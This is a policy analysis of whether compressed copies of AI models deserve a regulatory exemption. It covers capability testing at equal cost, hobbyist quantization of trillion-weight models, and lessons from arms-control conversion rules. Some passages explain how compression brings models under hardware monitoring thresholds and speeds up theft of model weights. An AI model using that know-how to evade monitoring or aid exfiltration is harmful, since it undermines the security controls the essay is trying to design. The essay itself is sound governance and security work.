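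The calculation assumes that the user can tell which attempt succeeded. Software that breaks into a computer either works or does not, so an attacker can often check it easily. *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports that in October 2026 the open model GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks on versions without those fixes, at roughly $1,000 each. At that price, a copy that halves the cost of an attempt is valuable. Extra attempts help much less if checking each answer takes weeks of laboratory work, or if one failure alerts the victim. A user who has two answers and picks one at random still has a 28 percent chance of being right.

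The 48 percent figure is also correct only if the two attempts are independent. If the copy always solves the same 28 of 100 problems and never solves the other 72, a second attempt adds nothing. Real models fall somewhere between these two cases, so two attempts would solve between 28 and 48 percent of the problems.

Halving a model's memory use doesn't always double the number of attempts it can make either. In the tests by Lian and colleagues, plain rounding to 4 bits made one small model's reasoning 42.5 percent longer. If each token took half the computing resources, the compressed copy could make only 14 attempts with the resources its parent needs for ten. Running attempts in parallel can raise that number. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) explains that a single user's computer often has spare processing power, so several parallel attempts take much less time than the same number in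 sequence.

#### What the experiments found

*Bits or permutations?* (2026) compares running a model once at higher precision with running it repeatedly at lower precision, using models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights. Each model answered the same multiple-choice questions with the options in different orders, and the results were averaged, so nobody had to check which attempt was right. Two passes at 8 bits used 3 percent more computing resources than one at 16 bits and scored about three points higher on both models. Two passes at 6 bits also beat one at 16. The advantage disappeared at 4 bits, where two passes scored 8.3 points below a single 8-bit pass on the smaller model and 2.1 points below on the larger. Averaging over option orders is not the same as retrying a hard problem, and 4-bit rounding tends to harm the performance of models this small more than that of large ones.

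*Not All Bits Are Equal* (2025) studies how best to divide a fixed amount of memory between a reasoning model's weights and longer reasoning. For very small models, extra memory was better used for more weights. Once the weights took up about as much memory as 4 billion weights stored at 8 bits each, it was better used for longer reasoning. An operator with a large model might therefore get better results by compressing it and using the freed memory for longer reasoning.

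*1-Bit Wonder* (2026) reports results that are more striking but less relevant to the exemption. It compares three models that each take up about 7.8 GB of weight memory: 4 billion weights at 16 bits, 12 billion at 4 bits and 31 billion at 1 bit. The models with more weights and fewer bits performed better overall, but they had gone through quantization-aware training, which the safe harbor would treat as training.

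#### Testing at equal cost

The non-increase test gives the parent and the copy the same number of attempts. The 8-bit copy in the example would pass, scoring two points below its parent, even though it could score up to 18 points higher than the parent on the same hardware. Certifiers should run a second comparison that gives both models the same budget, such as one workstation for a day or $1,000 of rented chips, and as many attempts as that budget allows.

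The certification should compare the models at several hardware budgets, because the result depends heavily on the smallest budget tested. On a machine with 600 GB of fast memory, a trillion-weight parent at 16 bits will not fit and solves almost none of the test tasks, while its 4-bit copy may solve 26 percent. On a large cluster the difference could be small, because an operator with enough chips can already run the parent for as many attempts as are useful.

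A compressed copy should not fail certification just because it is more capable than the original at the same running cost. Nearly every worthwhile copy would fail that test, so the exemption would cover almost nothing. The result is more useful for deciding who may have the copy and how the company must guard it.

### Large models on small machines

Hobbyists already run compressed versions of very large open models. Unsloth publishes many of them, and the table draws on its *Kimi K2*, *Kimi K2.6* and *Kimi K3*. The speeds for the two newer models come from Unsloth's *Run Kimi 2.6 Guide!* and *1-bit Kimi K3 vs Claude Opus 5 vs GPT 5.6*.

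| Model | Weights | Full-precision size | Compressed size | Reported speed when compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 1,090 GB | 245 GB | About 5 tokens a second, with a 24 GB graphics card and 256 GB of ordinary memory |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | 610 GB | 340 to 350 GB | Over 40 tokens a second, with 350 GB of memory |
| Kimi K3, "2-bit" | 2.8 trillion | 1,560 GB | 861 GB | Not given |
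| Kimi K3, "1-bit" | 2.8 trillion | 1,560 GB | 594 GB | 36 tokens a second on four Nvidia B200 chips |

Unsloth's files are less compressed than their names suggest, because Unsloth keeps the more important parts of the model at higher precision. The "1-bit" file averages 1.7 bits per weight. Moonshot also released Kimi K3 with most of its weights already at 4 bits, so a safe harbor would often apply only to compression below 4 bits.

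Those steps are enough to bring the hardware needed to run the model below the Scher draft's monitoring limits. Holding the full Kimi K3 takes at least nine B200s, which exceed the limits on both memory and computing capacity. By Nvidia's specifications, the four B200s that ran the "1-bit" copy have the computing capacity of about nine H100s and less than 800 GB of memory, so they would not need monitoring.

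Speed matters as much as size for some uses. At 5 tokens a second, a 10,000-token answer takes more than half an hour; at 36 tokens a second, it takes less than five minutes. A patient user could tolerate the slower machine for a few questions, but not for an agent that has to make hundreds of attempts.

It is harder to tell how much quality these copies lose. Unsloth reports about 90 percent "accuracy" for the 2-bit Kimi K3 and 79 percent for the 1-bit one, but these figures measure how often the copy's most likely next token matches the parent's, not how well the copy performs tasks. A copy that chooses a different token one time in five may still reach the right answer in other words, or it may go wrong early and never recover. Perplexity rises from 1.46 to 1.74 at 2 bits and 2.58 at 1 bit, which indicates real damage but doesn't show which skills suffer.

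### How far behind the frontier

The latest estimates of the gap between open models and the best closed ones mostly concern open models of any size, many of which need a data center:

- Epoch AI put the average gap in general capability since January 2026 at four months.
- AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, put the gap in cyber capability at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.
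- In October 2026, Epoch AI put the cyber gap at six to seven months.

When the leading models are improving quickly, a lag of a few months can mean a large difference in capability. CAISI, the US government's counterpart to AISI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open model at its release but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

The most recent estimate for consumer hardware is from August 2025, when Epoch AI found that models able to run on one top gaming graphics card, costing under $2,500, matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. It cautions that the real lag may be longer, because small models are more likely to be tuned for particular benchmarks. The estimate is now more than a year old and does not cover workstations with hundreds of gigabytes of memory. No comparable figure seems to exist for very large models that have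 been heavily compressed. A compressed copy trails the frontier by at least as much as the original does, and by more if compression has damaged it.

### Smaller files are easier to steal

The time a thief needs to copy model weights over a network is proportional to the size of the file. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) models this risk by assuming that the defender has a fixed chance of noticing the theft each day. If that chance is 2 percent, a thief who needs 100 days to copy a 16-bit model has a 13 percent chance of going unnoticed. Compressing the model to 4 bits cuts the copying time to 25 days and raises the chance of going unnoticed to 60 percent.

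Brown and colleagues argue that thieves can compress a model much further than ordinary users can, because thieves can restore the file before running it. They estimate that this could cut the time needed to steal a model from months to days. In their main test, they shrank a model with 1.5 billion weights about 16-fold and lost 1.6 percent on MMLU after retraining. Their suggestion that a 70-billion-weight model might shrink 160-fold has weaker support, because it is based on how closely the compressed weights resemble the originals, not on how well a restored model performs.

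A thief with access to the parent model can compress it without asking for an exemption, so the safe harbor adds little to the risk from theft. It adds more if companies respond by keeping many small copies in many places, or by guarding those copies less carefully because each is slightly worse than the parent.

### Reasons to worry less

Heavy compression eventually makes a model too weak to be worth running, but it is hard to predict when. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) reports that 4-bit copies of models with at least 1.5 billion weights trailed the best available precision by less than three points, but one 3-bit file solved only 7 of 542 programming tasks. Better calibration partly repaired it. Similarly, Unsloth reports that its 594 GB file of Kimi K3 had a perplexity of 2.58, while another publisher's larger 619 GB file had 54.6. An authority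 therefore can't assume that a low bit count makes a copy harmless.

If the parent model is already open, refusing to exempt a company's compressed copy protects very little, because anyone can download the parent and quantize it themselves. Scher and colleagues concede that no agreement could stop people from using weights that are already public. This is a strong argument for leaving existing open models alone, with one minor qualification. The gap in quality between the two Kimi K3 files suggests that making good copies of the largest models takes skill, so a skilled publisher saves everyone else the work. For a new model, officials deciding whether to approve the release of a 16-bit version should judge the risk on the assumption that 4-bit copies will be available within days.

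Outsiders can't compress a closed model because they don't have the original weights. Nathan Lambert argues in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* that even if someone released a model as strong as Anthropic's Mythos, far fewer people could run it than could download it. His rough guess, which he asks readers not to treat as fact, is that a model with 8 trillion weights would need about 100 H100s and cost $10,000 a day to run. A hundred H100s have 8,000 GB of memory, enough for one byte per weight. The weights would fit on 50 chips at 4 bits each, or on 22 at the 1.7 bits of the smallest Kimi K3 file. Compression would therefore greatly reduce the hardware needed, though a model of that size would still exceed the 16-chip line.

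Small models trained directly may be a bigger concern than compressed frontier models. The consumer models in the Epoch AI data have between 4 and 33 billion weights, and none is a compressed version of a frontier model. If developers can train small models to match last year's frontier models, a rule on compression will not stop capable AI from reaching home computers. However, the largest of these small models also need compression, because a model with 33 billion weights takes up 66 GB at 16 bits, about twice the memory of the gaming card in that estimate.

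Prices also vary more between models than compression can explain. AISI estimates that one long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Claude, whereas quantizing a model from 16 bits to 4 cuts its memory use by a factor of about four. DeepSeek's model got less far in the attack, and these are list prices, not the costs of running the models. Even so, a regulator who considered only quantization would miss the larger effect.

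These replies weaken the case for treating every compressed copy as a new danger. A narrower concern remains about large closed models with dangerous capabilities, because their size helps keep them under control.

### Conditions the exemption could carry

The authorities could let a company compress a model and run the copy but not release it. The Commerce Department's unenforced export framework similarly separated permission to modify a model from permission to move the result. The main reason for caution about release is that it is permanent. AISI points out that once weights are public, people can remove the safeguards, pass copies on and run them where nobody can monitor them.

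This condition would place little burden on most companies with closed models, because they serve customers from their own data centers. The definition of release would have to include giving the file to customers to run on their own machines. For parent models that are already public, the authorities could drop the condition. In the United States, the condition would probably need new rules, because the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models does not yet cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

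Keeping the parent's security duties is the easiest condition to justify. The copy has nearly all of the parent's capability, so it should have the same protection, and some safeguards need to become stricter as the file shrinks. Brown and colleagues discuss a proposal to limit how much data a server can send out. If the limit meant that stealing a 2,000 GB model would take a year, stealing its 500 GB copy would take three months, so the company would have to cut the limit to a quarter to keep the same protection. If customers need too much bandwidth for that, the company needs other defenses.

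Companies should also keep a register of every copy and its location. Brown and colleagues favor forensic watermarks, hidden patterns in the weights that help investigators trace a stolen file. They found these cheap and reasonably robust. A watermark changes the file, so the copy would fail re-execution unless the company put the watermark in the parent before registering the parent's hash, or declared it as a separate step that inspectors can repeat.

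A third possible condition would require the company to give notice when a copy's hardware needs fall below a set threshold. The company would report the file size, the working memory needed for a text of standard length, and the speed on a few reference machines. Inspectors would already know the file size from re-execution. Sensible thresholds would be the 1,280 GB limit for unmonitored clusters, the memory of a large workstation, and the memory of a gaming card. Compressing Kimi K3 from 1,560 to 861 GB would trigger a notice at the first threshold.

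Notice protects people only if the authorities can act on it. A report afterward is enough for a copy that will stay in a guarded data center, but if the company plans to release the copy, it has to give notice well before the release date. The company should also report how small the copy could easily become. Otherwise it could publish a 1,290 GB file, just above the threshold, and leave users to compress it below the threshold themselves.

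The strictest condition would exclude parent models above a certain level of danger from the exemption, so a company would need a permit to compress them at all. This is simple to state, but it would apply to the models that are most expensive to run. Brown and colleagues cite earlier work that found companies commonly serve models at a half or a quarter of their original size. A blanket exclusion would make ordinary service more expensive without making a well-guarded data center any safer.

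A narrower exclusion would work better. A company could compress a dangerous parent under the safe harbor as long as every copy stayed in monitored facilities, and would need separate approval to move a copy elsewhere. Whether a parent counts as dangerous should depend on what it can do in the equal-cost test as well as in a single attempt, since a model that rarely succeeds may still be dangerous in the hands of anyone who can afford to run it a thousand times.

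If testers later discover a dangerous ability in the parent, the authorities can suspend distribution of its copies, but they cannot recall files people have already downloaded. For new closed models, it would be reasonable to delay the release of any compressed copy until outside testers have finished testing the parent, even if the copy has already passed its own tests.

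## What arms control teaches about exempting converted items

Governments that agree to limit weapons have to decide how to treat a weapon that one of them alters instead of destroying. A bomber without its nuclear equipment can still fly, and a plant that made nerve agent can make ordinary chemicals. Negotiators have written rules for such conversions since the 1920s. Like a safe harbor for converted models, those rules cover which alterations qualify, who checks them, and what the owner may do with the result. But most of them reward an owner for giving up a capability, and a company that compresses a model is trying to preserve the model's capability.

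Writers on AI governance borrow from arms control. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) look for historical precedents for ten ways of detecting unauthorized training or data centers. For example, they suggest that countries could promise not to interfere with each other's satellite surveillance, as they did under the START nuclear treaties. Scher and colleagues discuss precedents alongside the articles of their draft agreement. Applying conversion rules to quantization and pruning is a further inference from the treaties, which neither paper supports.

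### Launch tubes and bombers that stopped counting

New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, was in force from 2011 to February 2026. It limited each side to 800 long-range missile launchers and nuclear-equipped heavy bombers, deployed or not, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty*. A launcher or bomber stopped counting toward the limit once its owner had made it unable to use the missiles or nuclear weapons it was built for.

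The United States applied this rule to 56 submarine launch tubes and 41 B-52H bombers. Pavel Podvig explains in *New START controversies* (2018) that the Navy altered four tubes on each of 14 submarines by removing the gas generators that eject the missile and bolting the covers shut. He had no details about the bombers, but understood that such conversions depend largely on a socket that connects a nuclear weapon's arming mechanism to the aircraft.

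According to SIPRI, a Swedish research institute, the American total fell from 1,124 in 2011 to exactly 800 in September 2017. The Arms Control Association gives the same total for February 2018, when the limit took effect. If the 97 converted items had still counted, the total would have been 897.

Russia refused to accept the result. "We cannot verify that," its foreign ministry said of the American figures (TASS, 2018). Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov complained to a Russian journal that Russia could not confirm the changes were irreversible, and said the converted items might carry up to 2,000 warheads (Interfax, 2018). Six months later his worst case was 1,286 (MPR News, *Russian official another nuclear pact with U.S. in trouble*, 2019). Even that is large compared with the treaty's limit of 1,550 deployed warheads.

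The United States replied that the treaty did not require conversions to be irreversible, and that Russian inspectors could check at any time that the tubes were still disabled. Podvig at first thought Russia was probably right and suggested pouring concrete into the tubes. After a reader pointed out that the treaty's protocol lets the owner choose any of several listed procedures, Podvig concluded that Russia's case was weaker than he had thought but still had some merit. The other side had to be able to confirm the results. If they were ambiguous, the owner had to give a demonstration, but the treaty did not require the demonstration to convince anyone.

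A safe harbor could easily have the same gap. A company could publish its quantization settings, show inspectors a matching file and say that settled the question, while the inspectors still doubted that the parent model was what the company claimed. Someone must have the authority to decide whether a conversion qualifies for the exemption.

The American defense also depended on inspections continuing. They stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. The tubes were still on the submarines, but Russia had lost its right to inspect them. The other side can therefore rely on a reversible conversion only as long as it can keep inspecting the converted items.

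Conversion may also have changed the treaty count more than it changed the forces themselves. The Federation of American Scientists' *New Data Shows Detail About Final Phase of US New START Treaty* describes the converted bombers as excess aircraft and reports that the number of bombers assigned to nuclear missions was about the same as in 2011.

In a smaller dispute, Russia accused the United States of relabeling four "silo training launchers", which counted under the treaty, as "training silos", a category the treaty did not contain. The United States argued that the silos could not launch a missile and so were not launchers. Podvig mostly agreed, but thought the United States should show Russia why it had stopped counting silos that it had reported under an earlier treaty. A company that described a round of fine-tuning as "extended calibration" would invite the same argument and have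 a much weaker case.

### Tanks into bulldozers

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), signed in 1990, capped the tanks, artillery and other heavy equipment of NATO and the Warsaw Pact. States had to destroy most of their surplus, but they could convert some of it to civilian use. The treaty's *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Reduction of Conventional Armaments and Equipment* limits conversion by vehicle type, purpose and number. Only nine types of vehicle qualify, among them the Soviet T-72 tank, and they can be converted only for 14 uses, such as bulldozers, cranes and fire engines. A state could convert 5.7 percent of its tanks or 150, whichever was more, up to a maximum of 750. A state with 10,000 tanks could convert 570.

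The procedure for a tank is specific enough for a mechanic to follow. Workers remove the turret and the equipment that operates the weapons, then weld or cut the breech, where the gun is loaded. They cut through the gun tube within 100 millimeters of the breech and sever one of the gun's mounts. Finally, they cut away the top armor from the front of the hull to the middle of the turret opening.

Other states could watch this work, and the owner could not refuse them. They could also inspect the finished vehicle, but not the stage in between, when workers turned the disabled hull into a bulldozer. *Article-by-Article Analysis*, a commentary on the protocol, says that each state had to accept only ten inspections of finished vehicles a year.

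A tank stopped counting toward the limit as soon as workers had disabled it, even though its conversion was not finished. The Soviet Union had asked for this so that it could meet its deadline. In return, the owner had to keep reporting the hull until the conversion was finished, and to destroy it if the conversion was not completed. A safe harbor could use a similar provisional status. Once inspectors had repeated the declared operation and confirmed that their result matched the company's file, the company could hold the copy in a guarded data center while testers measured its capability. If the copy failed the capability test, the company would have to delete it or apply for a permit.

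In addition to the detailed steps, the protocol has a general rule that reduced equipment must be beyond further military use or restoration, unless the protocol provides otherwise. The *Article-by-Article Analysis* calls this rule critical because it gives states a standard to apply when they disagree about whether someone has followed the steps properly. This combination of detailed steps and a general rule is the closest precedent for a safe harbor with two conditions, since the rule covers what the drafters failed to foresee.

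Two smaller provisions block particular kinds of cheating. States had to present each tank as a complete assembly, so that nobody could claim credit for destroying a working tank by collecting parts from derelict ones. Registering the parent model's hash before compression guards against a similar substitution. For artillery, workers had to destroy the breech as well as the gun tube, because some guns could have been restored with a spare tube. Similarly, anyone who has the parent model can restore a pruned model by copying the deleted experts back.

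By late 1995, states had disposed of more than 50,000 pieces of equipment, though the caps limited conversion to a minority of them. Expense was an obstacle for Belarus, which interrupted its reductions, said it would rather sell its surplus tanks than pay to destroy them, and resumed only after Western governments offered help. The treaty has since collapsed. Russia withdrew in 2023, and *The CFE Treaty Is Dead* (Simonet, 2025) asks whether the treaty's methods could still inspire a ceasefire in Ukraine.

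### Chemical plants that inspectors could revisit

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires states to destroy the plants where they made chemical weapons, but it lets them ask to convert a plant to peaceful production. The conditions appear in a part of the convention's verification annex, the OPCW's *Destruction of Chemical Weapons Production Facilities and Its Verification*. (The OPCW, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, administers the convention.)

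The state has to submit a detailed justification and a conversion plan, and explain how it will prevent the plant from remaining on standby for weapons work. OPCW inspectors visit within 90 days. The member states then decide together whether to approve the request. If any of them objects, they first hold consultations of up to 90 days. Conversion cannot begin until the state and the OPCW have agreed on how to verify it.

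The owner must destroy all the specialized equipment and remove whatever distinguishes the buildings from ordinary chemical works. Afterward, the plant may not handle any chemical on the convention's two most restrictive lists. It may make other highly toxic chemicals only if the OPCW's Executive Council finds that this poses no risk to the convention's purpose.

For ten years after the OPCW certifies the conversion, inspectors may enter at any time, look at everything and take samples for analysis. The owner reports on the plant's activities every year. When the ten years end, the council decides what further checks, if any, are needed.

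OPCW (2025) reports that 14 states declared 97 chemical weapons plants, destroyed 74 and converted the other 23. The United Nations says this work was complete by the end of 2018. Inspectors still visited two converted plants in Libya in 2024, at least five years after their conversion. According to an undated page from India's National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention, seven of the 23 remain under monitoring.

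Temporary conversions had a stricter test. Some states turned production plants into facilities for destroying chemical weapons, which kept dangerous chemicals and skilled staff on the site. The OPCW annex requires that reactivating such a plant take at least as long as reactivating one that is closed and under maintenance. Inspectors can therefore judge how hard a conversion is to reverse by estimating how long reactivation would take.

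A regulator could ask for a similar estimate when a company claims that a pruned copy is too weak to need the parent's security. Testers would measure how much retraining it takes to restore the lost skill. If 10²⁰ FLOP were enough, the copy should remain subject to the same requirements as the parent, because anyone holding it could restore the skill with a hundredth of the approval threshold in the draft by Scher and colleagues.

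### Diluted uranium

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material to make them. INFCIRC/153, the model for its agreements with these countries, allows it to end these checks, known as safeguards, on material that has been consumed, has been diluted until it is no longer usable for any nuclear activity relevant to safeguards, or has become "practicably irrecoverable", like traces of uranium locked in treated waste. The agency, not the owner, decides whether the material meets one of these conditions.

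Countries can also request exemptions for small quantities of nuclear material, but INFCIRC/153 caps the total a country may hold exempt at any one time, so many small exemptions cannot add up to a large one. Comparing every compressed copy with the original parent similarly keeps small capability gains from adding up unnoticed.

The best-known case of dilution shows how demanding the test for release is. Between 1993 and 2013, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of weapons uranium, from the equivalent of about 20,000 warheads, and sold it to the United States as reactor fuel. Weapons uranium is about 90 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and the fuel was typically about 4.4 percent. Russian plants turned the metal into a gas and mixed it with uranium enriched to 1.5 percent. Each kilogram of weapons uranium needed about 29.5 kilograms of the weaker material:

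(1 × 90 + 29.5 × 1.5) / 30.5 ≈ 4.4 percent.

American monitors visited the plants, and instruments at the mixing points measured the flow and enrichment of the gas. This was a separate agreement between two nuclear-armed states, so INFCIRC/153 did not apply. If it had, the fuel would not have qualified for release, because a reactor can still use it. Enriching the fuel again from 4.4 to 90 percent uranium-235 would also take about a third as much work as starting from natural uranium. This figure comes from the standard formula for enrichment work and assumes that the waste contains 0.3 percent uranium-235.

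The IAEA instead treats diluted uranium as less urgent. For planning purposes, it regards 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as a significant quantity if the uranium is highly enriched, and 75 kilograms if it is not. A regulator could similarly reduce the duties on a badly degraded model rather than remove them. The 2-bit copy of Mistral-7B that lost half its score in the tests by Cheng and colleagues would be a candidate if nobody could easily repair it.

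### Battlecruisers into aircraft carriers

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 stopped a race to build battleships and battlecruisers, and required the main naval powers to scrap many of those they had built or begun. To save money, it let each power convert two of these ships into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons. The converted ships could carry no gun larger than 8 inches, while the American ones would have had 16-inch guns as battlecruisers.

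The United States converted the *Lexington* and the *Saratoga*. Japan chose the *Akagi* and the *Amagi*, but an earthquake wrecked the *Amagi* in 1923, so Japan converted the battleship *Kaga* instead. The *Akagi* and the *Kaga* were two of the six carriers that attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941. By then, carriers were replacing battleships as the most important warships.

The treaty did not provide for inspectors, but they could not have prevented this anyway, because the navies did what the treaty allowed. Inspectors who compared only guns and armor would have certified that each ship had become much weaker, and would have missed the new danger, which came from aircraft.

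The negotiators also limited each fleet's total carrier tonnage, to 135,000 tons for the United States and Britain and 81,000 for Japan. Converted ships counted toward these totals, so conversion moved a ship out of one category and into another that had its own limit. Few people in 1922 could have known how much carriers would matter, but the limits already restricted how much carrier tonnage a fleet could gain by conversion.

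For compressed models, the new category is deployability, so copies that cross a hardware threshold need rules of their own.

### Five tests, applied to compressed models

Together, these regimes apply five tests to a converted item. No regime relies on all five equally, and a compressed model does well on only some of them.

| Test | Example from arms control | Quantization to 4 bits | Expert pruning |
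|---|---|---|---|
| Lost function | A converted tank has no gun | Usually fails, since most ability remains | Uneven, since one skill can survive while others fall |
| Difficulty of reversal | Diluted uranium needs re-enrichment | Fails if the parent is available | Fails if the parent is available |
| Visible difference | A converted tank has an open hull | File size and format reveal the precision, not the skills | The number of experts reveals the deletion, not the skills |
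| Named procedure | The CFE protocol specifies each cut | Passes if the authorities fix the settings | Passes if they also approve the data and scoring rule |
| Continued access | Inspectors can enter a converted chemical plant for ten years | Passes only while the copy stays in a monitored facility | Passes only while the copy stays in a monitored facility |

Failing the test of lost function matters less for a model copied under the safe harbor than for a converted launch tube. The tube leaves the treaty's count, so its owner has to show that it can no longer do its job. A company using the safe harbor does not have to show any loss, because the copy keeps its parent's duties. If the company later asks for lighter duties because the copy is weak, it is making the same kind of claim as the tube's owner and should have to prove that the function is gone and hard to restore.

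Visible differences should count for less with models than with weapons. The SALT II nuclear treaty of 1979 used the phrase "functionally related observable differences" for features that showed whether an aircraft could perform a particular mission. The link to function was essential because a new coat of paint would also be visible but wouldn't change what the aircraft could do. The visible features of a model file lack that link. A 4-bit file is the same size whether the company only rounded the model or fine-tuned it first, so an inspector can't tell from the size whether the model was fine-tuned, which is what matters most.

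### Where the analogy breaks down

The most serious difference is that the parent model survives conversion. Cutting up a tank's hull leaves one tank fewer, but a company that rounds a model has both the parent and the copy. It can load the parent file again, so it doesn't need to reverse the rounding, which would be impossible from the copy alone. Going from 16 bits to 4 discards 12 bits per weight, or 105 gigabytes for a model with 70 billion weights, and nobody can recover a weight of 0.337 from a stored 0.30.

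Requiring the company to delete the parent would not solve this. Inspectors who watch someone erase a disk still can't establish that no other copy exists. Deletion would also undermine the safe harbor's checks, which depend on keeping the parent under guard, whereas arms control usually requires that the original be gone.

A derivative model also keeps most of what made its parent valuable or dangerous. A 4-bit model can perform almost as well as its parent, whereas a bulldozer built on a T-72 hull is useless in a tank battle. No regime discussed here would have released an item from its limits if the item kept so much of its original function, except perhaps New START with its launch tubes, which led to a years-long dispute.

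Conversion can also make a model easier to move and therefore harder to contain, because a compressed model is smaller than the original and takes less time to copy. Converting physical items usually helps contain them. A converted chemical plant stays where it is, and a blended shipment of uranium is about 30 times heavier than the weapons material that went into it.

Numerical caps are much less effective for compressed models for the same reason. A limit of 750 converted tanks works because each tank takes labor and steel, but a limit on compressed copies would do little once one copy had left the company, since anyone could duplicate it at almost no cost.

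### Rules that carry over

The analogy is much stronger for procedure. Listing acceptable conversions in advance lets owners plan and inspectors know what to look for. But the list has to be precise. New START lacked detailed procedures, and Podvig mentions as one reason that Russia had complained about the cost of conversion under the earlier START treaty. If so, Russia contributed to the vagueness it later objected to. A safe harbor that permitted "4-bit quantization" without further detail would save companies some paperwork at first but lead to similar disputes later.

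The CFE treaty also let any state propose a new procedure, described in the same format as the existing ones, which became valid once the treaty's Joint Consultative Group approved it. Changes to the lists of eligible vehicles and civilian uses counted as minor technical matters. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis*, the provision for new procedures came from states that had a lot of equipment to dispose of and feared that the agreed methods would prove burdensome. AI companies would probably have the same worry, since compression methods change quickly. The body that maintains the list of exempt methods could accept new ones on similar terms, with each proposal giving the code, settings and a repeatability test in a standard format.

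The authorities could do better at inspection than arms control inspectors do. A Russian inspector could confirm that a launch tube was bolted shut, but could not measure how quickly the Navy might restore it. When a model has been quantized by plain rounding, the authorities can repeat the rounding and check every stored number. Few physical conversions can be checked so completely.

The CFE negotiators could not agree on a right to watch states shoot down surplus combat aircraft used as target drones. To compensate for the weaker inspection, they capped this method at 200 aircraft per state and required notification and documentary evidence within 90 days. A regulator could treat SignRound similarly if inspectors could match its results only within a tolerance. The company would have to submit fuller records and could make only a few attempts, so that it could not search for a copy with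 extra skills.

Someone other than the owner should decide whether a conversion is adequate. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives that decision to the member states, and INFCIRC/153 gives it to the IAEA. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the Coalition Technical Body would be the natural choice. The decision should also have a deadline, because a company that waits a year for a ruling on a routine 4-bit copy gets little benefit from an exemption.

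Drafters should also plan for the end of the agreement. The right to inspect converted tubes under New START disappeared, but the tubes remained. Compressed models would also outlast a failed agreement, and unlike submarines, they could spread within hours. Domestic law as well as the treaty should therefore require guarding the copies, keeping the register and preserving the parent model, so that these duties continue if the agreement fails.
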